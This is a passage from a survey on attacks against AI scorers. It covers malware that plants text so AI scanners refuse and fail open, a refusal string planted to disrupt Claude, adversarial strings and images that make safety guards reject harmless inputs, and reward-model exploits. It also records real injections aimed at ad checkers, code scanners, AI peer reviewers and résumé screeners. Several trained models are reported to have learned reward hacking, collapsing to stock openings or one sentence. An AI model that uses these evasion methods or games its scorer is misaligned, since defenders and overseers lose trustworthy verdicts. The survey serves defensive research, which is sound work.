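Other malware has since used similar methods. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported a case in August in which a malicious Windows script contained the fake request. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) gives the technique its name. The evidence shows what the attackers intended, but public reports don't identify any model or product that the technique defeated, according to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *This macOS malware can avoid AI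 analysis with gaslighting prompts*, describes Gaslight, macOS malware that tries to make AI analysis show errors, which could also leave a scanner without a verdict. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, uses the term "AI-analysis evasion" for malware authors' attempts to obstruct or defeat automated analysis.

### How a refusal becomes a pass

A system can fail open even if no one chose that policy. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety classifier stops a response from Claude, the API still returns the code for a successful request and records the refusal in a separate field. In a batch, a refused request counts as "succeeded". Monitoring that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. If the scanning software then searches the response for a malware report and finds none, it may record the file as clean.

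The model writes some refusals as ordinary text, and some rejected inputs produce error codes, so checking for one kind of refusal isn't enough. It is safer to pass a file only when the response contains an explicit clean verdict, and to treat everything else as no verdict.

A refusal can also persist. If an application keeps the offending text in the conversation history, Claude will continue to refuse until the application removes it. Anthropic used to document a test string that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* how an attacker could plant the string in a file, a log or a document that a retriever might select. A single copy in a stored conversation could block every later reply. Anthropic had stopped the string from working by May 2026, but other text that triggers a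 filter could have the same effect.

People used the string both to disrupt Claude and to keep it away. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), published under the name of an AI agent built on Claude, someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The software engineer Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal blog to keep Claude from reading it, hoping to reduce spam from language models.

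### Making guards reject harmless requests

A guard can also return a definite but wrong verdict. Kanwat's forged tasks could cause this if the added passage was harmful. Researchers have also searched directly for inputs that cause false positives.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, inserted short strings into safe requests. They started with an openly harmful prompt, then shortened and altered it while keeping the guard's verdict at "unsafe". Using a copy of Llama Guard 3, they found strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, that blocked 97.4% of safe requests when added at the end. Without limits on vocabulary, strings inserted at random positions still blocked 83.5%. Short requests were easier to block than long ones.

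Attackers without a copy of Llama Guard 3 could still block 51% to 87% of requests by trying many strings and observing the results. Attacks on GPT-4o, a general model tested on its own refusals, succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time. Strings optimised against Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. With two of the defences tested against the attack, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked over 10% of safe ones.

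This attack requires more access than a forum post provides. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the template that a user's software adds to each request, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. Text in a retrieved document could have a similar effect if the guard reads it alongside the answer, but the attacker would have less control over its position and the text around it.

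The attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) uses images, so the attacker doesn't need to alter a user's software. In the study's scenario, the attacker posts ordinary-looking pictures online, and other people later upload them to an AI service. The attacker has a copy of the guard that screens images and text, but doesn't know what those people will ask.

Let I be the harmless image, δ the small change to its pixels, T a sample user request, and f the part of the guard that turns an image into a vector. Let z₁ to z_N be the vectors of N unsafe images. The attack looks for a δ that minimises

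−log P(unsafe | I + δ, T) + λ·D,

where D = −log[(1/N) Σ exp(cos(f(I + δ), zⱼ)/τ)]. The first term makes an "unsafe" verdict more likely for the sample requests. The second, D, falls as the altered image's vector moves closer to those of the unsafe images, with nearby ones counting most. The constant λ balances the two terms, and τ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. Because the attack changes how the guard represents the image itself, it can work with requests the attacker has never seen.

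The experiment used 100 harmless images from each of two datasets, with ten new requests written for each image. When pixels were changed by up to 16 levels on a scale of 255, the four guards wrongly rejected 75.6% to 85.9% of the image-request pairs. They rejected almost none of the pairs with unaltered images, partly because the researchers had replaced any request that caused a false alarm when paired with the original image. With an earlier method, optimised only on sample requests, one guard blocked 96.5% of those requests on one dataset but 68.7% of the new ones. With the new method, it blocked 82.8% of the new ones.

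Shi and colleagues could also choose which reason the guard gave for rejecting an input, such as violence or sexual content, with success rates of 77% to 81%. A service that penalises users for repeated violations might punish someone for uploading an innocent photograph.

The images worked poorly on guards other than the one they targeted, with success rates below 4%, so an attacker needs to know which guard a service uses and have a copy of it. Simple image processing was only a partial defence. With changes limited to 8 levels, compression reduced the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. The paper calls the changes imperceptible based on example images and an automatic measure of similarity, not a test with human viewers.

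### Failing open and failing closed

The choice between failing open and failing closed matters only when the scorer gives no verdict.

| Scanner's result | Failing open | Failing closed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Blocks the file | Blocks the file | If the verdict is wrong, an honest user loses a harmless file |
| Clean | Lets the file through | Lets the file through | If the verdict is wrong, malware can run |
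| No verdict | Lets the file through | Holds the file back | Failing open may let malware run, while failing closed may delay or deny a harmless file |

Failing closed defeats the malware trick, because a refusal no longer gets the file through. But it also makes denial of service easier, because an attacker can block a harmless file just by causing a refusal, whereas a fail-open policy would require a false "malicious" verdict. Neither policy stops the altered images, because the guard returns a definite "unsafe" verdict for them.

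Suppose a share p of files is malicious, and the scanner gives no verdict on a share q of malicious files and r of harmless ones. Let M be the cost of letting one malicious file through and H the cost of holding back one harmless file. Failing closed costs less when

p·q·M > (1 − p)·r·H.

Suppose one package in 1,000 is malicious and always triggers a refusal, and the scanner also refuses 1% of harmless packages. Failing closed then holds back about ten harmless packages for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if letting malware through does more than about ten times as much harm as holding back a harmless package. If an attacker makes the scanner refuse every harmless package too, failing closed holds back 999 harmless packages for each malicious one.

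Refusals are common in security work even without an attacker. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. These were requests for help, not file scans, but the results suggest that a filter that fails closed could hold back a lot of legitimate material.

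Sending refused files to a different check reduces this problem. Zscaler ThreatLabz and Cohen both recommend escalating these files instead of clearing them, and Cohen suggests conventional code analysis, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious programs) or a human reviewer. In the Shai-Hulud case, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, yet it ran a script during installation, which is suspicious regardless of a language model's output. Anthropic advises retrying a refused request on another model. That could have worked here, since several models completed the analysis, but an attacker could write text that triggers more than one filter. Human reviewers also have limited time, and an attacker could flood them with harmless files that trigger refusals.

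How long a system can wait depends on its purpose. Zscaler ThreatLabz already recommends that developers wait before installing new package releases, so a few hours of extra checking may cause little inconvenience. A customer waiting for a reply is less patient. If the support assistant's guard refuses to judge a draft, the system could leave out the forum post and generate a new answer from the company's own help pages.

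Cohen also recommends putting the file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model to treat it as data. This may help against embedded instructions, but a separate filter that reads the whole input can still react to the weapons request. Cohen argues that text written to manipulate an analyser is itself a warning sign, and it is a good reason to examine a file more closely. It doesn't prove that the file is malware, because Aphyr's blog contained the refusal string too.

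## Can untrusted text steer a reward model that selects or guides outputs?

The support assistant's generator can write several drafts of a reply, and a reward model can choose which one the customer sees. The reward model gives every draft a score, whereas a scanner can refuse to answer and leave the software without a verdict. One draft therefore scores highest even if all of them are bad. If the fraudulent forum post has influenced some of the drafts, the scores determine whether the customer receives one of those.

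Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the other. This widens the score gap between preferred and rejected answers like those in the data, but it doesn't set any particular score for text unlike them.

### Three ways to use the score

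The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The generator writes n answers independently, the reward model scores each, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this method and a softer version of it. Soft best-of-n picks answer i with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / Σ exp(λrⱼ),

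where rᵢ is the answer's score and the sum runs over all n answers. When λ is 0, the choice is random. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

A process reward model scores each step of reasoning, given the question and the earlier steps, so software can use it before the answer is complete. In a step-by-step search, the generator proposes several next steps, and the software keeps the one with the highest score and repeats the process. The software can also rank finished solutions by their last, lowest or average step score. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) uses a process reward model to select among several lines of reasoning when checking numerical claims.

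Reward-guided decoding applies the reward to every token. The generator's weights stay fixed, as *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) explains, and the reward steers the text while the generator writes it. If y is the answer so far and v a possible next token, the decoder ranks the tokens by

log p(v | x, y) + λ·r(x, y + v).

The first term is the generator's own log-probability for the token, and the second is the weighted reward for the answer with that token added. The expression comes from taking the logarithm of a formula in Khalaf and colleagues and dropping the part that is the same for every token. An exact version would have to account for every way the answer could continue, which would take far too much computation, so practical decoders score the unfinished answer.

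Suppose the generator is about to write the first digit of the company's phone number in a draft. It gives the correct digit a probability of 90% and the first digit of the fraudulent number 5%, so the correct one is 18 times as likely. The reward model scores the draft 2 with the correct digit and 4 with the fraudulent one. With λ = 2, the fraudulent digit gains 4 in log-probability relative to the correct one. That multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, which makes it about three times as likely as the correct digit.

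### From a forum post to a winning draft

Like the output guard, the reward model usually receives the forum post's content only through drafts that quote its phone number, repeat its claims or copy its wording. If the developer also gives the reward model the retrieved passages, the post appears next to every draft, so it affects which draft is chosen only if it changes some drafts' scores more than others.

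Best-of-n can turn a rare fault in the drafts into a common fault in the replies. If each draft has a probability p of containing text that the reward model overrates, at least one of n drafts contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, that is 56% for 16 drafts and 96% for 64. If the overrated draft always wins, best-of-64 sends the attacker's text to nearly every customer, compared with one in twenty for a system that writes a single draft.

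This calculation assumes that the drafts are independent and that p is the same for every question. In practice, all the drafts for a question share the same retrieved passages, so the risk may be concentrated in some questions. For a given average p, variation between questions always lowers the share of batches that contain an affected draft. If half the questions have a p of 10% and the rest have a p of zero, the average is still 5%, but only 41% of batches of 16 contain an affected draft. At the extreme, the text appears in every draft for 5% of questions and in none for the others, so the rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of drafts.

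The calculation also assumes that the reward model's bonus for the text is large enough to get an affected draft selected. The bonus needed grows with the number of drafts. If clean drafts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3, so an otherwise average draft needs a bonus of about that size. If the reward model gives the text no bonus, an affected draft is selected 5% of the time and nothing is amplified. If it penalises the text, best-of-n removes almost all of it.

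A step-by-step search gives the text more chances to appear in a candidate. Sampling four candidates at each of ten steps makes 40 draws, and if each has a 5% chance of carrying the text, at least one does in 87% of searches. Each new step also builds on the steps already kept, so a hostile step chosen early stays in the context.

### A seller's image and a web agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this route directly. They wrote 200 attack tasks for agents that use classified-ad, forum and shopping sites. The attacker was another user of the site, such as a seller, who could change only their own listing. In the main experiments, the attacker made small changes to the pixels of one product image so that a captioning model described it in words the attacker chose. This required a copy of the captioning model.

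One of the agents uses a simple tree search, in which a language model proposes several actions and a value function scores them to select one. The value function serves as a reward model, and its input includes the attacker's text in the caption. The researchers gave the hostile caption to different parts of the agent and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Part of the agent that received the hostile caption | Attack success rate |
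|---|---|
| Action-proposing model, in an agent with no value function | 31% |
| Action-proposing model only | 26% |
| Value function only | 8% |
| Both | 38% |

A value function that saw a clean caption blocked some attacks, while one that saw the hostile caption made the agent less safe than it was with no value function. The 8% result isolates the effect of selection because the proposing model had a clean caption. That model rarely suggested the attacker's action, but when it did, the value function could score that action highest. This is how amplification works in best-of-n, where a rare candidate wins because the scorer overrates it.

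The difference between 31% and 38% is about 14 tasks out of 200, so its exact size is uncertain. The agent also searched only one step ahead. An evaluator that reviewed the agent's whole attempt and could trigger a second one gave similar results, with 25% success when only the evaluator had a clean caption and 36% when neither part did.

The complete route from untrusted text to a reward model's choice among written drafts has only been inferred. The product-search experiments by Yin and colleagues showed that hostile text in a document can change what a generator recommends, but that system had no reward model. Studies of reward models show that some texts get undeserved scores, but in those studies the researchers, or a model trained on the scores, wrote or edited the answer. No one has measured how often a generator copies the kind of text that a reward model overrates.

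### Small edits to prompts and answers

Some of the edits tested in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) resemble text that an outsider might supply. The paper applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher. The edits should leave that ranking unchanged. One edit put a copy of the better answer in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Another added comments that labelled each line of the better program as bad and each line of the worse one as good, without changing how the programs ran.

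All ten reward models lost accuracy, and under some edits they did worse than random guessing. In the mathematics problems, correct final answers had one format and wrong ones had another, and swapping the formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The researchers controlled the prompt and both answers, and for the misleading comments they had to know which program was better. An outsider would have less control, but the results show that reward models respond to added text unrelated to quality.

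They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the human rating and ỹ a paraphrase of y, the training minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term keeps the score close to the rating, and the second penalises a change in score when only the wording changes. On chat questions, the edits lowered the accuracy of the model trained with both terms by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a model trained normally. On reasoning questions, they lowered it by 15.8 points, compared with 20.7. The model trained with both terms was less accurate on unedited questions, scoring 90.5% on chat compared with the normal model's 93.6%. Even so, when each model selected the best of 64 answers, a language model acting as judge preferred the selections of the model trained with both terms.

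### Added tokens and process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked three process reward models for mathematics. They had the models' weights and added optimised tokens to flawed solutions to raise their scores. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, then tried them on eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition. The table gives average scores on the 2025 solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

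| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

Sequences of 100 tokens pushed scores on flawed reasoning above 0.9 only with the smallest model, although the paper's introduction reports the result without that qualification. The larger Skywork model's scores rose slightly, and the Qwen model's scores fell. Eight solutions are also too few for a precise estimate. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to how the software combines its step scores. It uses the lowest one, so an attack must raise the weakest step's score without lowering any other.

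Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested the effect of this choice on the same Qwen model. They changed correct solutions so that the final answer was wrong, sometimes adding confident steps that pretended to check the work. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and the attacker adds m steps with an average of ū, the overall average changes by

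m(ū − r̄) / (k + m).

For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.7. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, while the lowest score stays at 0.1. With averaging, the search found 44 edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score, by up to 0.294, compared with one such edit when the lowest step score was used. In another process reward model, from RLHFlow, the largest gain was 0.005.

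Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step protects against added text only if that step stays in the solution and its score doesn't change. An edit that removes or rewrites the step can still raise the minimum. The rule would also help an attacker who wants to get a good draft rejected, because one copied sentence with a low score is enough to do it.

Some changes to a solution raise its score without affecting whether it is correct. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added redundant steps, reordered steps or inserted confident wording in 4,687 solutions. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen reward model's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases, and reordering steps raised the Math-Shepherd reward model's score by more than 10% in 32.8% of cases.

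A false statement copied from a retrieved document would be a more realistic problem for the support assistant. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into mathematical reasoning, the Qwen model lowered its scores by 0.78 on average, but Skywork lowered its scores by only 0.15. They also paired solutions with unrelated questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but the paper's averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20), so that comparison is hard to interpret.

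In their last experiment, they trained a small language model to maximise a process reward model's score on competition problems, and it produced hostile text that nobody had designed. With the smaller Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a scorer that detects the first wrong step does not penalise it.

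With Skywork, the solutions' average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. The paper therefore attributes about 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it doesn't reflect better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attack model to write whole answers that a reward model would score too highly. A language model outputs a series of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. The researchers looked up those numbers in a different or shuffled vocabulary, which turned readable answers into jumbled fragments. They then trained the attack model on the scores the jumbled text received. This required no access to the reward model's weights, but it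 required a very large number of scores.

The test used 100 new prompts, with eight attack answers for each. An attack answer counted as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The two reward models use different scales, so their scores are not comparable.

| Source of the answer | Llama-based reward model: average score | Success rate | Qwen-based reward model: average score | Success rate |
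|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack model, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack model, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, so high accuracy on ordinary answers didn't prevent the failure. The reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar, since they gave random tokens low scores. The attack model found the patterns that worked through training. Before training, only about 1% of its answers with a shuffled vocabulary succeeded against the Llama-based model.

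An outsider would have trouble using this attack against the support assistant. The attack model controlled the entire answer, whereas a forum post can influence a draft only through a generator meant to write a helpful reply. A generator is unlikely to copy pages of gibberish, and short excerpts might not work either. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the different-vocabulary answers to the Llama-based model, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 at the full 2,048.

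The risk is more direct when outsiders submit whole answers for a reward model to rank, as in a contest or automated essay grading. An entrant who can get enough scores from the model could use this method. A simple check for readable language would probably catch these particular answers, though the experiment did not test one.

### Stock openings and a retrained verifier

The stock openings that fooled judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* were also discovered during training. A judge compared a model's answers with reference answers, and the model received a reward of 1 for each "yes" from the judge. The training collapsed, and the model began to write only these openings.

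The researchers then tested ten such responses, including punctuation and a blank space, on several judges. As in the gibberish experiment, the hostile text was the entire response. The table shows how often each judge accepted one as correct, averaged over the ten responses and five problem sets, and the rate for the worst combination.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
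| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 judged answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained with 20,000 extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Master-RM is the researchers' repaired judge, or verifier. To make the extra examples, the researchers had a model write reasoned answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. They removed any that overlapped with the ten test responses.

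The paper credits this addition with the near-zero rates, but most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary training on 160,000 answers, which alone cut the average to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case. They did not make the verifier reject good answers indiscriminately, since its accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.5% on the standard part of a verification benchmark and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the hard part. Li and colleagues' larger automated search later found responses that Master-RM did accept, so the near-zero rates for these ten strings do not extend to every short response.

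Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics. On school-level word problems, it cut the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to assess the answer, the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

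A forum post is unlikely to make the support assistant send a reply that is only a colon. It might lead the assistant to add a stock phrase to a longer draft, but these experiments did not measure how much that would raise the score. Their results apply more directly to people who submit their own answers to an automated grader.

### Relying less on the highest score

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value (the "winner's curse"). Similarly, the draft with the highest score is more likely than the others to be one the reward model has overrated. As n grows, real quality may improve at first and then decline, even though the winning score keeps rising. Under their assumptions, quality has at most one turning point, so a developer can look for the best value of n.

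Their term for stopping near that point is hedging. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and more trustworthy ratings, perhaps from a slower and more expensive judge. It converts the scores to percentiles. For soft best-of-n, it then looks for the λ at which

Cov(true quality, score percentile) = 0

among the answers the system would select. With a smaller λ than this, relying more on the score still improves quality on average. With a larger one, it makes quality worse.

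One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model deliberately made wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-n gave answers with true scores about 10% higher than those from ordinary best-of-n. Another experiment trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and tested them on 800 prompts. Tuning λ avoided the decline in quality where too much selection would have caused one. If a small model's scores were consistently misleading, the best λ was 0, which ignores the reward model.

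None of these experiments included injected text, but hedging might limit its effect. If an injection raises one draft's score by 3 above 15 others with equal scores, best-of-n always picks that draft. Soft best-of-n picks it 57% of the time with λ = 1 and 15% of the time with λ = 1/3. Converting scores to percentiles would help further, because gibberish with an enormous score would then count no more than any other top-ranked answer. These methods also make the system less likely to pick a good draft when the reward model rates it correctly.

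Calibrating λ is the weak point under attack. A developer would normally tune it on ordinary answers, where the reward model may be fairly reliable. The forum post later changes how the score relates to quality, but only for questions that retrieve it. A λ that works well on average could still be much too high for those questions.

Reward-guided decoding has a similar remedy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) capped the reward for each token in ARGS, one such method. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers generated for 1,000 prompts with answers generated without any reward. When the reward had a large weight, capping it lowered the reward model's scores, but the answers matched or beat the unguided ones more often than they did without the cap. In the phone number example, a cap of 2 would give both digits the same reward, and the correct one would again be 18 times as likely.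 The cap would not help if the fraudulent number appeared in a well-written draft with an ordinary score, because the reward model cannot identify the real number without the company's records.

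## What attacks on scorers have been seen in real use?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments. The malware that tries to make scanners refuse is an exception, and other real attacks have appeared in advertising, software, academic publishing and recruitment. Researchers can usually show that hostile text exists, and they can often tell from its wording what kind of system it was aimed at. It is harder to show that the text worked, because they need the scorer's verdict and some idea of what the verdict would have been without the text.

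### A scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 versions of much the same message, each trying to get an AI system to approve the advertisement. Some were invisible to people, some were encoded or translated, and some appeared only after the page had loaded, when a quick scan might already have finished. One imitated a data format that a checking system might use and included its own approving result, much like the forged labels that fooled judges and guards in experiments.

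The attack was clearly aimed at an ad checker, because its wording addresses one and claims that a compliance team has already validated the advertisement. Whether it worked is unclear, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like this worked on a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 nevertheless calls the case a "bypass" in its heading, and some press coverage went further, reporting that the attack had defeated a commercial moderation system. The use of 24 versions doesn't support that reading, since an attacker who could see that one version worked would have little need for the other 23.

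Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of the injections in Unit 42's data according to the text of its report, but 5.5% according to the description of its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's shares add up to 99.5% with it and only 95.5% with the lower one. The report gives no total, so the number of these attempts is unknown. Other pages targeted other kinds of scorer. A site impersonating a betting company presented itself as the official one, apparently so that AI search tools would recommend it, and a personal website instructed AI screeners to rate its owner as extremely qualified. Unit 42 ranked all these cases by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which techniques succeeded.

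### A message to AI scanners in an npm package

The package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 imitates a popular add-on for checking JavaScript code. When a developer installs it, a script copies the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sends them to the attacker. According to Koi, a software security company, version 1.2.1 also contains a sentence claiming that the code is legitimate and has passed testing. The program never uses this sentence, so its only plausible audience is a model reading the source code.

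A user uploaded the package to npm in February 2024. On 20 February, a scanning project called OpenSSF Package Analysis identified version 1.1.6 as malicious. npm left the package in place, and vulnerability databases listed only that version, so developers who installed later ones had no warning. Almost two years later, Koi's scanner, which looks for text meant to manipulate AI security tools, flagged version 1.2.1. Koi reported nearly 17,000 downloads. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported 18,988 and said the package was still available.

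Those downloads don't measure how well the sentence worked. They include versions of the package without the sentence, and the package stayed on npm because npm did not act on a correct detection by an ordinary scanner. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a security tool, and in the only recorded encounter it exposed the package as malicious.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

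*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that hidden instructions for AI reviewers were discovered in June 2025 in several papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before or during peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers. Ten had text asking for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review the authors wanted. The aim is explicit in these cases, but the list doesn't record how any reviewer's software responded. Some commentators consider the practice legitimate self-defence against reviewers who hand their work to a model.

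*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that major venues prohibit reviewers from using language models to write reviews, while the AI conference AAAI and Stanford's Agents4Science have introduced AI reviewers. A ban doesn't necessarily prevent prompt injection, because reviewers may use language models anyway. The paper cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects machine-written text, that 21% of reviews at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were AI-generated.

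Hidden instructions were still turning up in November 2026, when Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described two cases. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for errors and misconduct in papers, found the first in a preprint, where tiny text inside a figure matched the colour of the graph. The journal version doesn't contain the text. The second was in a paper published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Their confirmation is unusually good evidence of intent, but the paper's acceptance doesn't establish that the instructions worked, since human reviewers may have recommended it without using a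 model.

### Testing reject-to-accept attacks on 13 models

Sahoo and colleagues tested such text by adding one of 15 kinds of attack to the last page of a paper in tiny white type. They then used a standard tool to convert the PDF to plain text, as an automated review system would. Each model scored the paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a total of 21 or more counted as acceptance. The eight open models reviewed 200 documents: 125 papers that ICLR had rejected, 45 papers it had accepted, and 30 conference templates with no scientific content. The five proprietary models reviewed 50 documents of the same kinds.

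The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to each model's acceptance rate, compared with its rate for the same documents without added text. The median is across the 15 attacks.

| Model | Most effective attack | Median attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (22B) | +86.3 | +25.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | +81.6 | +51.4 |
| Falcon 3 (10B) | +66.8 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | +47.7 | +31.2 |
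| gpt-oss (20B) | +46.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +38.6 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | +37.5 | 0 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | +35.4 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 |

The highest "decision flip" rate in the paper's abstract, 86.26%, is the rise in one open model's acceptance rate under one attack. The calculation includes blank templates and papers that ICLR had accepted, so the figure isn't the share of rejected papers that became acceptances. The results for the proprietary models are coarse because the samples are small. A rise of two points is one paper out of 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of 13 points is about six papers.

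Tulu 3's acceptance rate rose by exactly the same amount under 11 of the 15 attacks. The model may have given a fixed grade whenever it processed hidden text like this, regardless of what the text said. Testing it with harmless hidden text would help show whether the attacks persuaded the model or just disrupted its grading. Other attacks backfired. For example, claims that other researchers had unanimously endorsed the paper lowered GPT-5's total by about one point out of 35.

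Most of the tested attacks were more elaborate than the blunt commands in the 18 preprints. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) studied simple injections in 1,000 machine-written reviews of ICLR papers and found acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any injection, so even an injection that always worked would change fewer than 5% of their decisions.

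The gap between open and proprietary models is consistent with the later finding by Wanjura and colleagues that simple injections had little effect on most frontier models. In 2026, hiding a command in a paper is therefore probably wasted effort if the reviewer uses a leading model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, still finds that models vary widely and that some are highly vulnerable.

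### Hidden text in job applications

The best figures on real attacks come from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Its detector first looked for text that a person could not see, such as tiny text or text matching the background. It then used a language model to judge whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

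This figure could be too high or too low, although Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. Manual checks on part of the data suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. The researchers also inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of that group could still have been manipulated. That would be some 1,800 missed résumés, compared with the roughly 720 manipulated ones that the two detectors correctly found. The true rate is therefore probably near 1% but could be several times higher.

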